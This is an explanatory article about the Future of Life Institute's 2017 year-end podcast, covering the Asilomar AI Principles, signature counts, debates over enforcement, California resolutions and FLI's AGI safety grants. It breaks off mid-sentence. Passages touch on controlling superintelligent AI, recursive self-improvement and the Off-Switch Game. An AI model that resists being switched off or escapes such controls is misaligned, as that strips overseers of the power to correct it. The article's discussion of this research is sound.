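# The Future of Life Institute's podcast "Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018"

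## What the episode is and who speaks in it

*Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* is a podcast episode in which ten founders and staff members of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) look back on 2017 and discuss their hopes for the year ahead. FLI is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It released the episode on 21 December 2017, after a year of nuclear tension, a new UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, and fast progress in AI. FLI's biggest project that year was a conference at Asilomar, California, which produced the 23 non-binding Asilomar AI Principles for AI research and policy.

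Everyone who speaks in the episode is from FLI, including the host, its communications director. The episode is therefore a good guide to what these people cared about at the end of 2017, but it isn't a reliable way to judge how well they had done.

### FLI in 2017

FLI was three and a half years old. The *Future of Life Institute* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists five founders: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya (or Victoria) Krakovna, and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. According to *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014), FLI launched on 24 May 2014 in an MIT auditorium, where Alan Alda moderated a panel on the benefits and risks of new technology.

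FLI became known in AI through a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers barred journalists and required the speaker's permission to share any talk or remark, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The sessions covered AI and the economy, the route to human-level AI, law and ethics, and the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly become far more intelligent than people. Elon Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. In *2015*, a review of the year for FLI's newsletter, Conn (2015) reported that about 80 people attended and nearly all signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. At the end of the conference, Musk announced that he would donate $10 million for such research. FLI received nearly 300 applications and that July awarded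 $7 million to 37 research teams, with money from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

Those teams were still the largest item in FLI's budget two years later. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* puts the year's spending at $2 million. About $1.2 million of that, or 61 percent, went to AI research projects, mostly as the second instalment of three-year grants from a programme FLI had set up in 2015. Outreach and education took 26 percent, and conferences, nuclear projects and project support took the remaining 13 percent. The tax data on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page show similar total expenses of $1,952,106, against revenue of $2,305,931, almost all of it from donations.

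FLI was small. Its annual report lists a core team of six, and volunteers did much of the other work. Its tax filing reports zero for both officers' pay and other salaries, so FLI must have paid its staff under another heading, if it paid all of them. For comparison, FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024.

### The form of the episode and its speakers

FLI's podcast, which started in 2015, usually had a host and two guests. In this episode, the host, Ariel Conn, introduces each subject in a sentence or two, and then two or three colleagues speak about it in turn in short recorded statements. They hardly ever respond to one another, though Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry sound as if they were in the same room when they discuss a workshop they had organised together. The edited version leaves out most of Conn's questions and any follow-ups.

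All the founders except Tallinn take part, four of the five, along with the entire core team. Eight of the ten speakers had given their titles a year earlier in the previous year-end episode, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016). Jessica Cussins joined in 2017. Stanford HAI's *Jessica Cussins Newman* page, which uses her later name, lists her position at FLI as AI policy specialist.

| Speaker | Role | Main subjects |
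|---|---|---|
| Ariel Conn | Director of media and communications; host | Links between subjects, the nuclear ban |
| Max Tegmark | President and co-founder; physicist at MIT | Technology and wisdom, Asilomar, new grants, autonomous weapons |
| Anthony Aguirre | Co-founder; physicist at UC Santa Cruz | Principles and policy, autonomous weapons, forecasting |
| Victoria Krakovna | Co-founder; AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind | Asilomar, new grants, the Future of Life Award |
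| Meia Chita-Tegmark | Co-founder; psychologist | Value alignment, the award, public debate |
| Richard Mallah | Director of AI projects | Map of safety research, new grants, talks to AI researchers |
| Jessica Cussins | AI policy specialist | Ethics initiatives, autonomous weapons, industry |
| Lucas Perry | Project coordinator | Value alignment |
| Tucker Davey | Core team; interviews grant recipients and writes about their work | Safety research, the award, young people |
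| David Stanley | Project and volunteer coordinator | Translations, China, web pages on nuclear weapons |

Tegmark speaks first, on what nuclear weapons and AI have in common. Conn then recalls the negotiations for the nuclear ban treaty and moves on to Asilomar, which gets the longest discussion. The next topics are the state of AI safety research and the episode's one piece of news, a grants programme for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform humans on all cognitive tasks. The episode then covers autonomous weapons and *Slaughterbots*, FLI's short film about them; forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive; and value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour accord with human values.

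The last third, which is looser, covers the Future of Life Award, given to a Soviet naval officer for preventing a nuclear launch in 1962. It then turns to work that Conn thinks most listeners will not have heard of: a trip Mallah made to a technology conference in Beijing, 55 translated web pages in nine languages, and FLI's membership of the Partnership on AI, which Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and others had set up. Most of the explicit hopes for 2018 come at the end.

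### Tegmark's opening argument

Tegmark begins with Kim Jong Un, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, and argues that the year's nuclear drama is "really very connected" to the year's progress in AI. Both, he says, involve technology so powerful that it is unclear whether people have the wisdom to manage it. He mentions biotechnology as another example but does not elaborate.

He had made the argument at greater length in the Future of Life Institute's 2016 episode, describing a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. In the past, people stayed ahead by learning from mistakes. They invented fire and, after a number of accidents, the fire extinguisher. But with nuclear weapons or very advanced AI, the first big accident might leave no one to learn from it, so people need the wisdom beforehand.

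This argument is strong for nuclear weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's annual report, Tegmark describes a world in which nuclear war comes through miscalculation, error or terror "if we merely wait long enough", and the arithmetic supports this. If the chance of war each year is a constant *p*, the probability of getting through *n* years without a war is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If *p* were 1 percent, for example, the probability of a war within a century would be about 63 percent. But *p* need not stay constant. Smaller arsenals and better warning systems would lower it, which is why people campaign for them.

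The AI half was harder to argue in 2017 because the technology Tegmark feared did not exist yet, so there were no arsenals to count and no past near misses from which to guess at *p*. The comparison gives a reason to start early but little guidance on what to do, and in practice FLI did quite different things in the two fields. It tried to stigmatise nuclear arsenals through a treaty, and it funded technical research on AI. Autonomous weapons were the only AI problem for which it sought a ban, as it had for nuclear weapons.

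The argument also depends on whether anyone can steer technology. Aguirre is frustrated by the idea that it rolls on like a steamroller and people have no say in where it goes. He is encouraged by the drafting of the Asilomar Principles, where researchers asked what world they wanted in ten or fifty years. Tegmark, just back from the field's biggest conference, is more fatalistic about the pace. He says AI is happening "whether we like it or not" and the task is to complement it with safety research. Nobody in the episode proposes slowing AI down. By March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had changed its mind, and its *Our history* page records its open letter calling for a pause on training any AI system larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

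### Existential hope

The episode's title includes the technical term "existential hope", which none of the speakers use. The term comes from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), a four-page report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cotton-Barratt and Ord arrived at it while working on the definition of its opposite, existential risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord tested this definition on a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out exactly the sort of event people should try to prevent. But if it is one and humanity later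 escapes, the loss was never permanent, as the definition requires. They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability.

Suppose the future is worth 100 units in expectation before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing, and people have a 2 percent chance of an escape that would restore everything. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 2, which is an existential catastrophe. Losing the last chance of escape would be another, because expected value would fall from 2 to 0. But if people do escape, expected value jumps from 2 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a jump an *existential eucatastrophe*, borrowing J.R.R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Their main real example is the origin of life. *Existential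 hope* is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

Most of what FLI's speakers hope for falls well short of that definition. A weapons treaty would lower a risk, and translated web pages spread information. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also offer a broader reading, in which people pursue existential hope when they try to make the world well prepared for whatever obstacles come, and Tegmark's talk of wisdom fits that. But nobody can measure existential hope in this broader sense. Showing that the Asilomar Principles raised the expected value of the future would require a probability for each future and an agreed view of what makes a future good.

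FLI's people had been using "existential hope" more loosely for some time. In the 2016 episode, Mallah called it the "flip side" of existential risk and wanted to encourage more positive visions of the future. Perry wanted to produce more material about existential hope. In the 2017 title, the phrase seems to mean little more than optimism about the long run.

### The episode beside FLI's written reports

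The 2017 annual report covers the same year and much of the same material as the episode, and it contains nearly all the numbers. Besides the budget, it records 160 donations, four of them from donors who gave at least $100,000 each, and 33 academic papers produced in 2017 by teams FLI funded. Several pages list publications by 15 of the grant holders, though a few date from 2016. In the report, FLI also thanks Musk for the donation that allowed the grants programme to continue. Three people in the episode praise the new grants round, but none of them mentions Musk or any sum of money.

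The episode instead shows what motivates the speakers. Davey senses defeatism in his own generation and sometimes shares it, but says that working at FLI has given him the opposite outlook. Mallah is relieved that AI researchers no longer push back when he lectures them on safety. Aguirre admits that people were still only formulating AI policies and that "not that much action has been taken anywhere", which is franker than any sentence in the annual report. The report omits some activities entirely, including the value alignment workshop, the work on forecasting and the Partnership on AI.

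The report has a long chapter of "major accomplishments" but none on failures, and nobody in the episode names an FLI project that went wrong or that FLI dropped. The bad news in both comes from outside FLI, mostly from nuclear politics.

FLI also did not use its year-end episodes to review earlier predictions. In December 2016, Tegmark thought that Trump and Putin were both signalling that they wanted to get along, and that if serious arms reductions followed, 2017 would be the best year on nuclear weapons in a long time. A year later, he opened with the nuclear drama and did not revisit that hope.

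The Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018) appeared exactly one year after the 2017 episode, with six guests, only two of them from FLI. Conn asked Tegmark and Aguirre about FLI's greatest successes of 2018. Tegmark named four: a pledge by companies and researchers not to build lethal autonomous weapons, $2 million in grants for AGI safety, California's endorsement of the Asilomar Principles, and a second Future of Life Award. Conn's companion post, *Planning for Existential Hope* (2018), and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) list the same four. Some of these match hopes from the year before, but nobody checked the earlier list for what was missing. Aguirre, who had hoped that 2018 would be a turning point on autonomous weapons, said he was happy to see how much support there still was for controlling them. Two months later,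 in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), Tegmark wrote that the UN effort to limit these weapons had collapsed.

### The hopes for 2018

None of the hopes in the 2017 episode comes with a number to reach. The grants programme and the nuclear web pages are the closest to commitments, since anyone could check a year later whether they existed. The main ones are these:

- **AI policy:** governments, companies and other organisations adopt many more laws, standards and agreements on AI, and good ones (Aguirre).
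- **Grants:** the new programme attracts strong proposals and adds to research on the long-term safety of AI (Tegmark, Krakovna, Mallah).
- **Technical meetings:** more events where researchers present actual progress on safety (Krakovna).
- **Autonomous weapons:** 2018 becomes a turning point (Aguirre), with a louder call for an international ban (Cussins).
- **Forecasting:** more questions, predictions and expertise on when powerful AI will arrive (Aguirre).
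- **Value alignment:** FLI and others pursue it more vigorously, and teachers use FLI's maps of the field (Perry).
- **Other disciplines:** researchers from different fields get past their jargon and work on AI together (Chita-Tegmark).
- **Nuclear weapons:** new interactive web pages explain why countries keep their arsenals and what the public thinks of them (Stanley).
- **The public:** a richer debate about AI (Chita-Tegmark), and young people who feel they can do something about the biggest problems (Davey).

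## The Asilomar AI Principles and the step from principles to action

Aguirre hoped for many more laws and standards on AI, which presupposed agreement on what the rules should achieve. FLI sought that agreement at Asilomar and formally achieved it. Nearly everyone at the conference accepted the 23 principles, and thousands of people signed them afterwards. But signing did not commit anyone to anything specific, and FLI later asked for much more.

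### How FLI drafted the Principles

Work on the Asilomar principles began in 2016. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), FLI's staff read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and simplified the list into a first set of principles. They then surveyed the people coming to the conference, who suggested changes and additions, and the staff revised the list heavily before the meeting.

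At Asilomar, small breakout groups went through the revised list. They improved some principles, added several new ones, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only principles that at least 90 percent of them supported. Its 2017 annual report puts attendance at 146, so if everyone voted, a principle needed 132 votes.

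The voters had varied backgrounds. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander recalls sharing a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and a UN chemical weapons inspector. He had told the organisers he was unqualified to attend, but they persuaded him to come. Because FLI chose the guests, 90 percent support among them does not show 90 percent support among AI researchers. The high threshold also favours bland wording, since few people anywhere would usually reject a sentence that nine in ten of such a mixed group accept.

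### What the Principles ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides its principles into three groups. Five address research issues, such as funding work on beneficial uses of AI and getting developers to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Thirteen address ethics and values, and include privacy, auditable explanations in court cases, shared prosperity, and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five, which Tegmark was proudest of, address "longer-term issues".

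The value alignment principle, number 10, is in the middle group. Under it, designers should build highly autonomous AI systems so that people can be sure the systems' goals and behaviour will match human values for as long as the systems operate. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who signed the principles, wanted it to cover less autonomous systems too, including those where a person makes the final decision. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, complained to Gizmodo that people at Asilomar talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values are.

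Three of the longer-term principles matter most here:

- Capability caution (19): because experts disagree, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
- Recursive self-improvement (22): this is a process in which an AI system improves its own design, and the improved system then does the same again, possibly faster each time. It is the usual explanation of how an intelligence explosion might happen. Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly raise their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".
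- Common good (23): developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across the board, only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals", and everyone should benefit from it, not just a single country or company.

The common good principle sets out what superintelligence should be for but doesn't forbid it, and the capability caution principle makes no forecast. Only three of the 23 principles use the word "must"; nearly all the others use "should". None names a person or body to check compliance.

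### What the signatures prove

More than 1,500 people had signed the Principles by 31 January 2017, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose staff had helped to develop them. Gizmodo soon counted nearly 2,300 signatories, of whom 880 were AI or robotics researchers. In its 2017 annual report, FLI counted 1,273 AI researchers among the signatories, which supports Tegmark's figure of "over a thousand" in the podcast. The total had passed 3,800 by August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). By June 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others had signed, according to the text of a California resolution in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023). FLI's own page still showed the same total, 5,720, more than two years later, so signing had evidently stopped.

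Fewer than a third of the signatories work on AI or robotics. People can add their names through a form on FLI's page, which lists everyone outside those fields, including the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, under "other endorsers". Other descriptions are more flattering. In 2018 FLI wrote of more than 3,800 "AI researchers and experts", and the California resolution calls all 3,923 others "leaders in government, industry, and academia".

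The researchers who signed the Principles included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in the field. Tegmark notes in the podcast that the Principles contain the terms "superintelligence", "existential risk" and "recursive self-improvement". He argues that with such signatories, it is now "impossible for anyone to dismiss" these concerns as coming from people who have no clue about AI.

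The claim is right in the narrow sense that nobody could still say only outsiders worried about superintelligence. But people could dismiss the worry in other ways, and signing the Principles did not commit anyone to sharing it. Someone could sign all 23 because of the ones on privacy. The vote at the conference is better evidence of concern about superintelligence than the thousands of later signatures, because participants judged each principle separately.

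FLI published comments from signatories, and two of them show that people who signed the principles could still differ over capability caution. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist because he opposed any unjustified assumptions. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman general AI was coming very soon, an idea he saw as a distraction from bigger and nearer problems. He worried much more about job loss, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people, than about a system deciding to do so on its own. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, wanted to go further than the principle. He argued that safety researchers should assume the worst case, as cryptographers do, and expect AI to become as capable as it possibly can, because they would still be in great shape if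 they turned out to be wrong.

Yampolskiy's analogy with cryptography leaves out a trade-off. A cipher that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands weaker ones, so planning for the worst case covers the rest. Research on controlling a superintelligence, however, does not help someone who has lost a job to a much simpler system, and the two problems compete for money and attention. Weld's worry was therefore reasonable, but it is hard to find signs that nearer harms were neglected. When staff of a California Assembly committee summarised public fears about AI in July 2023, they listed job losses, manipulation, surveillance and bias alongside human extinction.

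Some prominent researchers continued to dismiss the danger outright. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, signed the Principles, but by 2023 he was calling people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers", according to *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be ...*, a post on the EA Forum. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, so ignorance of the field doesn't explain either side's view.

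The better evidence that the concern had become mainstream also dates from 2023. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* confirms that LeCun had not. The statement is about extinction, so nobody could have signed it out of concern for privacy. Asilomar may have helped make the concern mainstream, but the success of large language models seems the likelier cause. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* links that success to the greater attention such letters received in 2023.

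Mallah said in the podcast that he no longer met with pushback, but this is weaker evidence than any of the above. His example was a talk he had given the day before to AI researchers and entrepreneurs in Boston. People who attend a talk on AI safety are probably more sympathetic than most, and a polite audience may disagree without saying so. In the annual report for the same year, Tegmark called AGI safety the topic that "remains most controversial". He also wrote that the Principles "had real teeth", meaning that they explicitly mentioned superintelligence and existential risk.

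### Can principles work without enforcement?

The Asilomar AI Principles are boldly worded, but as Gizmodo pointed out, developers could violate them without consequences, and nobody had made any provision for enforcing or updating them.

Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the problem goes deeper than missing penalties. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and a review had found that many of them resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In Mittelstadt's view, these principles work in medicine because of four supports that AI development lacks. First, doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first, while AI companies owe that kind of duty to their shareholders. Second, doctors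 have professional norms built up over centuries and revised after disasters, as when the Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi medical experiments. Third, ethics committees and professional boards turn principles into decisions about actual cases. Fourth, doctors who break the rules can face sanctions.

Without these supports, developers decide for themselves what "fairness" or "dignity" requires. People who endorse the same word can want incompatible things, and they find this out only when someone has to build a system. For example, Principle 11 calls for AI that is compatible with both human rights and cultural diversity, which is easy to support until a local custom conflicts with a right. Aguirre regarded such vagueness as a strength at this early stage and told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways". Another response, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency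 About the Purpose and Means*, argues instead that unless developers are open about their systems, the public has to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities well.

Defenders of principles can answer that principles change what members of a profession expect of one another, and that rules work badly without those expectations. A doctor who doesn't believe in patients' autonomy, for example, will get the consent form signed without making sure the patient understands the operation. Lin made a similar argument in 2017 about the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The United States had never joined the treaty but had abided by it "so far", he said, because breaking such a strong norm would be politically damaging.

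This is a good argument for having principles as well as laws, not instead of them. Mittelstadt objects only to relying on principles alone. A norm also needs someone who will notice a violation and penalize it, which is hard when the violation is in how a company trains a system in private.

### The Partnership on AI

Conn asked how to move from principles that everyone accepts to actions that everyone can support. Aguirre could point only to "little bits of legislation here and there". Cussins was most excited by the growing number of initiatives on ethical and beneficial AI around the world. She was right that they were multiplying. Mittelstadt counted 84, but they were mostly further statements of principle.

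The only initiative Cussins discusses in any detail is the Partnership on AI, which FLI had recently joined. She names Apple among its founders, but Apple joined after the launch, in January 2017, with the status of a founding member, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple joins ethical AI research group as founding member* (2017). Conn's *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (2016) covers the September 2016 launch and names leaders from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Facebook. The Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* also counts Apple as a founder, so Cussins was following the official version.

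Aguirre left a Partnership meeting in October 2017 feeling hopeful. Representatives of almost all the key organisations in AI discussed how to turn values such as transparency and fairness into best practices, and some talked about the Asilomar Principles directly. The Partnership's board has equal numbers of directors from businesses and non-profits, which gives outsiders a voice but no power to penalise a company.

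Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) still lists FLI as a partner, along with all the founding companies and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Companies supplied 53 percent of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropy supplied the rest. Its work that year included guidance on AI-generated media, on collecting demographic data and on documenting the effects of large models after release. This is roughly what the founders promised in 2016, when they set out to "formulate best practices", though companies remain free to ignore the guidance.

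### California's two resolutions

FLI seemed to have more success with politicians. During 2018 it worked with Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, on a resolution supporting the Principles. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) shows that the Assembly passed it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August. In its 2018 annual report, FLI calls the resolution a "new law".

California's ACR-215 was an Assembly Concurrent Resolution, a formal statement by both houses that does not go to the governor for signature, and it did not require companies to change anything. According to the California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the measure "would express the support of the Legislature" for the Principles as guiding values for AI development and policy.

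Five years later Josh Hoover, another Assembly member, introduced ACR 96, which the committee's staff described as "virtually identical" to the earlier resolution. The only action it required was for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the author. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023. The Senate referred it to its judiciary committee nine days later, but it went no further. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, marks the resolution as enacted in November 2024, but CalMatters lists it as "Failed" and records no Senate vote.

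The staff analysis of ACR 96 also lists four bills from the same session that would have done more than express support. Two of them, one for a state office of AI and one for a legal framework on automated decisions, had already stalled in appropriations committees. A third had been postponed by its author, and the fourth, for an inventory of the state's high-risk automated systems, was waiting for a hearing. Politicians found it much easier to endorse all 23 principles than to put any of them into effect. When the analysis was written, no organisation, including FLI, had registered support for ACR 96.

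### Rules by 2026, and FLI's new demand

In March 2023, six years after the voluntary Asilomar principles, FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* repeated the principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance. It then added: "Unfortunately, this level of planning and management is not happening". The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and 31,810 people signed it. In October 2023 FLI and the youth organisation Encode Justice called for specific US policies, including licensing for AI.

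Enforceable rules arrived unevenly. The European Union went furthest with its AI Act, which includes duties for companies that make general-purpose models. The Partnership on AI reports that EU bodies approved a Code of Practice in 2025 as meeting the Act's requirements. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to comply with the Act either way. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines for violations. Both laws turn parts of the Asilomar list, mainly those on safety and transparency, into enforceable duties. Neither law comes close to settling whether anyone may build superintelligence, or for whose benefit.

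In other areas, companies still set the limits. In February 2026, after the US Department of War issued an ultimatum over such limits, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in which Tegmark said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and urged lawmakers to put the limits into law. FLI was also working on the kind of nearer-term harm Weld had in mind. In March 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

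The biggest change is in FLI's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A developer could go ahead under the 2017 common good principle by claiming to serve humanity, whereas the prohibition would make every developer wait until others were convinced that it was safe.

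FLI also sought support beyond the leading AI researchers whose signatures it had emphasized in 2017. In 2025 it advertised a coalition that also included faith leaders, actors and national security staff. More than 106,000 people signed the statement, over 18 times as many as had signed the Asilomar Principles. Like the Principles, the statement is an open letter with no legal force. Its two conditions are also vague, because FLI does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or how much public support would be enough.

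## Research on AI safety: grants, value alignment and forecasts

The second Asilomar principle calls for funding research on making AI beneficial, which FLI could do itself. The podcast's main announcement was a second round of research grants, this time only for work on AGI safety. FLI paid for the grants out of Musk's original $10 million.

### Was there "virtually no funding"?

Tegmark said that since FLI's first round of grants in 2015, funders had taken up near-term problems, such as making today's buggy and hackable systems trustworthy. He argued that FLI should turn to superintelligence, "since there is virtually no funding for that kind of safety research". The day before, FLI had written more cautiously of "relatively few resources" in its call for proposals, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017).

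Tegmark's version of the claim is inaccurate, though the more careful version is correct. Karnofsky, then head of the Open Philanthropy Project, wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that it had recommended about $40 million in grants on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 alone. Most of that, $30 million over three years, went to OpenAI, but not all of it should be counted as safety funding. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI, and that the main attraction of the grant was a partnership that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board.

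Excluding OpenAI, about $10 million remains, five times what FLI later awarded. Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that mainly researches how to control AI far more capable than people. That grant alone was nearly twice the size of FLI's second round. Open Philanthropy (2017) also recommended $2.4 million over four years for safety research at Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal.

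AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives a broader estimate of spending. It counts only organisations that explicitly work to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, which spent perhaps $6.6 million in 2016 and were forecast to spend $10.5 million in 2017. FLI helped to pay for the research behind these figures. According to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support*, FLI received $100,000 from Open Philanthropy in May 2017, mainly to run a call for proposals on the risks of advanced AI. Judging by the date, this was probably the call discussed here.

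Still, $10 million is very little for a field, and much of it depended on a single funder. Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, said that few other funders had entered the area and that it still looked highly neglected. Krakovna attended the same conference as Tegmark but came away with a milder impression. MIRI's newsletter (2018) quoted her view that near-term safety was now mainstream and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream".

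A better argument for the grant round than the one Tegmark gave is that a field with one dominant funder needs somewhere else for people to take ideas the funder doesn't like. Dewey described Open Philanthropy's approach to academics as personal and hands-on, with staff spending a lot of time talking to professors before making a grant. That works well for people the staff already know or think to contact. Anyone could enter FLI's competition, including researchers without academic credentials.

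### How the competition worked

FLI opened the competition on 20 December 2017. It expected to give each project about $50,000 to $400,000 over up to three years. Very roughly, 70 percent of the money would go to computer science and related technical fields, and 30 percent to economics, law, ethics, policy, education and outreach.

Applicants had to send a summary of at most 500 words, a rough budget and a CV by 25 February 2018. A panel screened these and, on or about 23 March, invited the best applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 20 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them. FLI planned to announce the winners by 31 July and pay them from 1 September.

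Every project had to be relevant to AGI. Beyond that, the reviewers' main criterion was expected impact per dollar, which included the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding. Under this rule, a project with a 5 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit (an expected value of 5) beats an equally expensive one with an 80 percent chance of producing 5 units (an expected value of 4). Long shots can therefore win funding if their potential benefit is large enough. But for research on machines that don't exist yet, reviewers have to guess both the chance and the importance of success, so a persuasive applicant can gain a lot by exaggerating the importance.

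*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) announced the ten winners of FLI's grants on 25 July, six days ahead of schedule. The grants ranged from $78,289 to $276,000. According to FLI's annual report for 2018, 181 teams had requested a total of $47 million, an average of about $260,000 each. FLI therefore funded 5.5 percent of the applicants and 4.3 percent of the money requested. In the first round it had funded 37 of nearly 300 applicants, about 12 percent. The three projects on governance, AI races and economics received 29 percent of the money, almost exactly the share FLI had expected to spend outside the technical fields.

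Open Philanthropy read the initial proposals in FLI's 2015 round and found them strong overall, but with significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's information had implied, so the $45 million of research that FLI left unfunded can't be assumed to have all been good. The number of applicants is better evidence that people wanted to work on the subject. Open Philanthropy also turned away nearly everyone who applied for its new AI fellowship, choosing seven PhD students from more than 180 applicants in May 2018.

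### What the first round had achieved

Open Philanthropy had put $1,186,000 into the first round, and it reviewed the results about 18 months into the projects. It had a stake in the results, and FLI's staff saw the review before publication, but it reported its findings frankly. Dewey thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the competition. Eight more grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway. Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

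Open Philanthropy was surprised by how little many of the projects cost. They averaged around $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost. It had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as AI safety without changing it.

The publications listed in the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2017 give some grounds for that worry. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Stuart Russell's group, is directly about control. In it, a machine that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to let itself be switched off, because it can treat the attempt as evidence that stopping is best. But the list also includes a paper on bounds for random constraint problems and another on traders who manipulate share prices with fake orders. These may be good papers, but it's hard to see how they help anyone control a powerful AI system.

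FLI tried to prevent this in the second round. It told applicants that it would not fund "fishing for money", and that it would stop paying for any such project it had funded by mistake. It also required every project to be relevant to AGI, which made relabelling harder, though a determined applicant can connect almost any machine learning work to AGI.

### Four projects from the second round

The Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* describes ten varied projects. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for a programme on the governance of AI. It covered Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify agreements on AI, and the features of AI systems that might shape countries' strategies. Dafoe moved the programme to Oxford and published a long research agenda in 2018. The programme later became the Centre for the Governance of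 AI, an independent organisation, and is probably the most durable result of the grant round, though FLI was not its only funder.

The Anh Han at Teesside University received $224,747 to model AI races with evolutionary game theory. In these models, developers choose whether to take precautions. Skipping them is faster but risks a disaster, and developers copy whichever strategy is working for others. In 2020 Han and three colleagues published results from such a model. They found that when a decisive lead can be gained quickly, developers who ignore safety tend to win, which leaves everyone else worse off. When the race is long, regulation can do harm by slowing useful, low-risk innovation. The policy advice therefore depends on forecasts of how far away powerful AI is.

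Owain Evans at Oxford received $225,000 for *factored cognition*. This project tested an assumption behind a proposal by Paul Christiano for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It works roughly like this:

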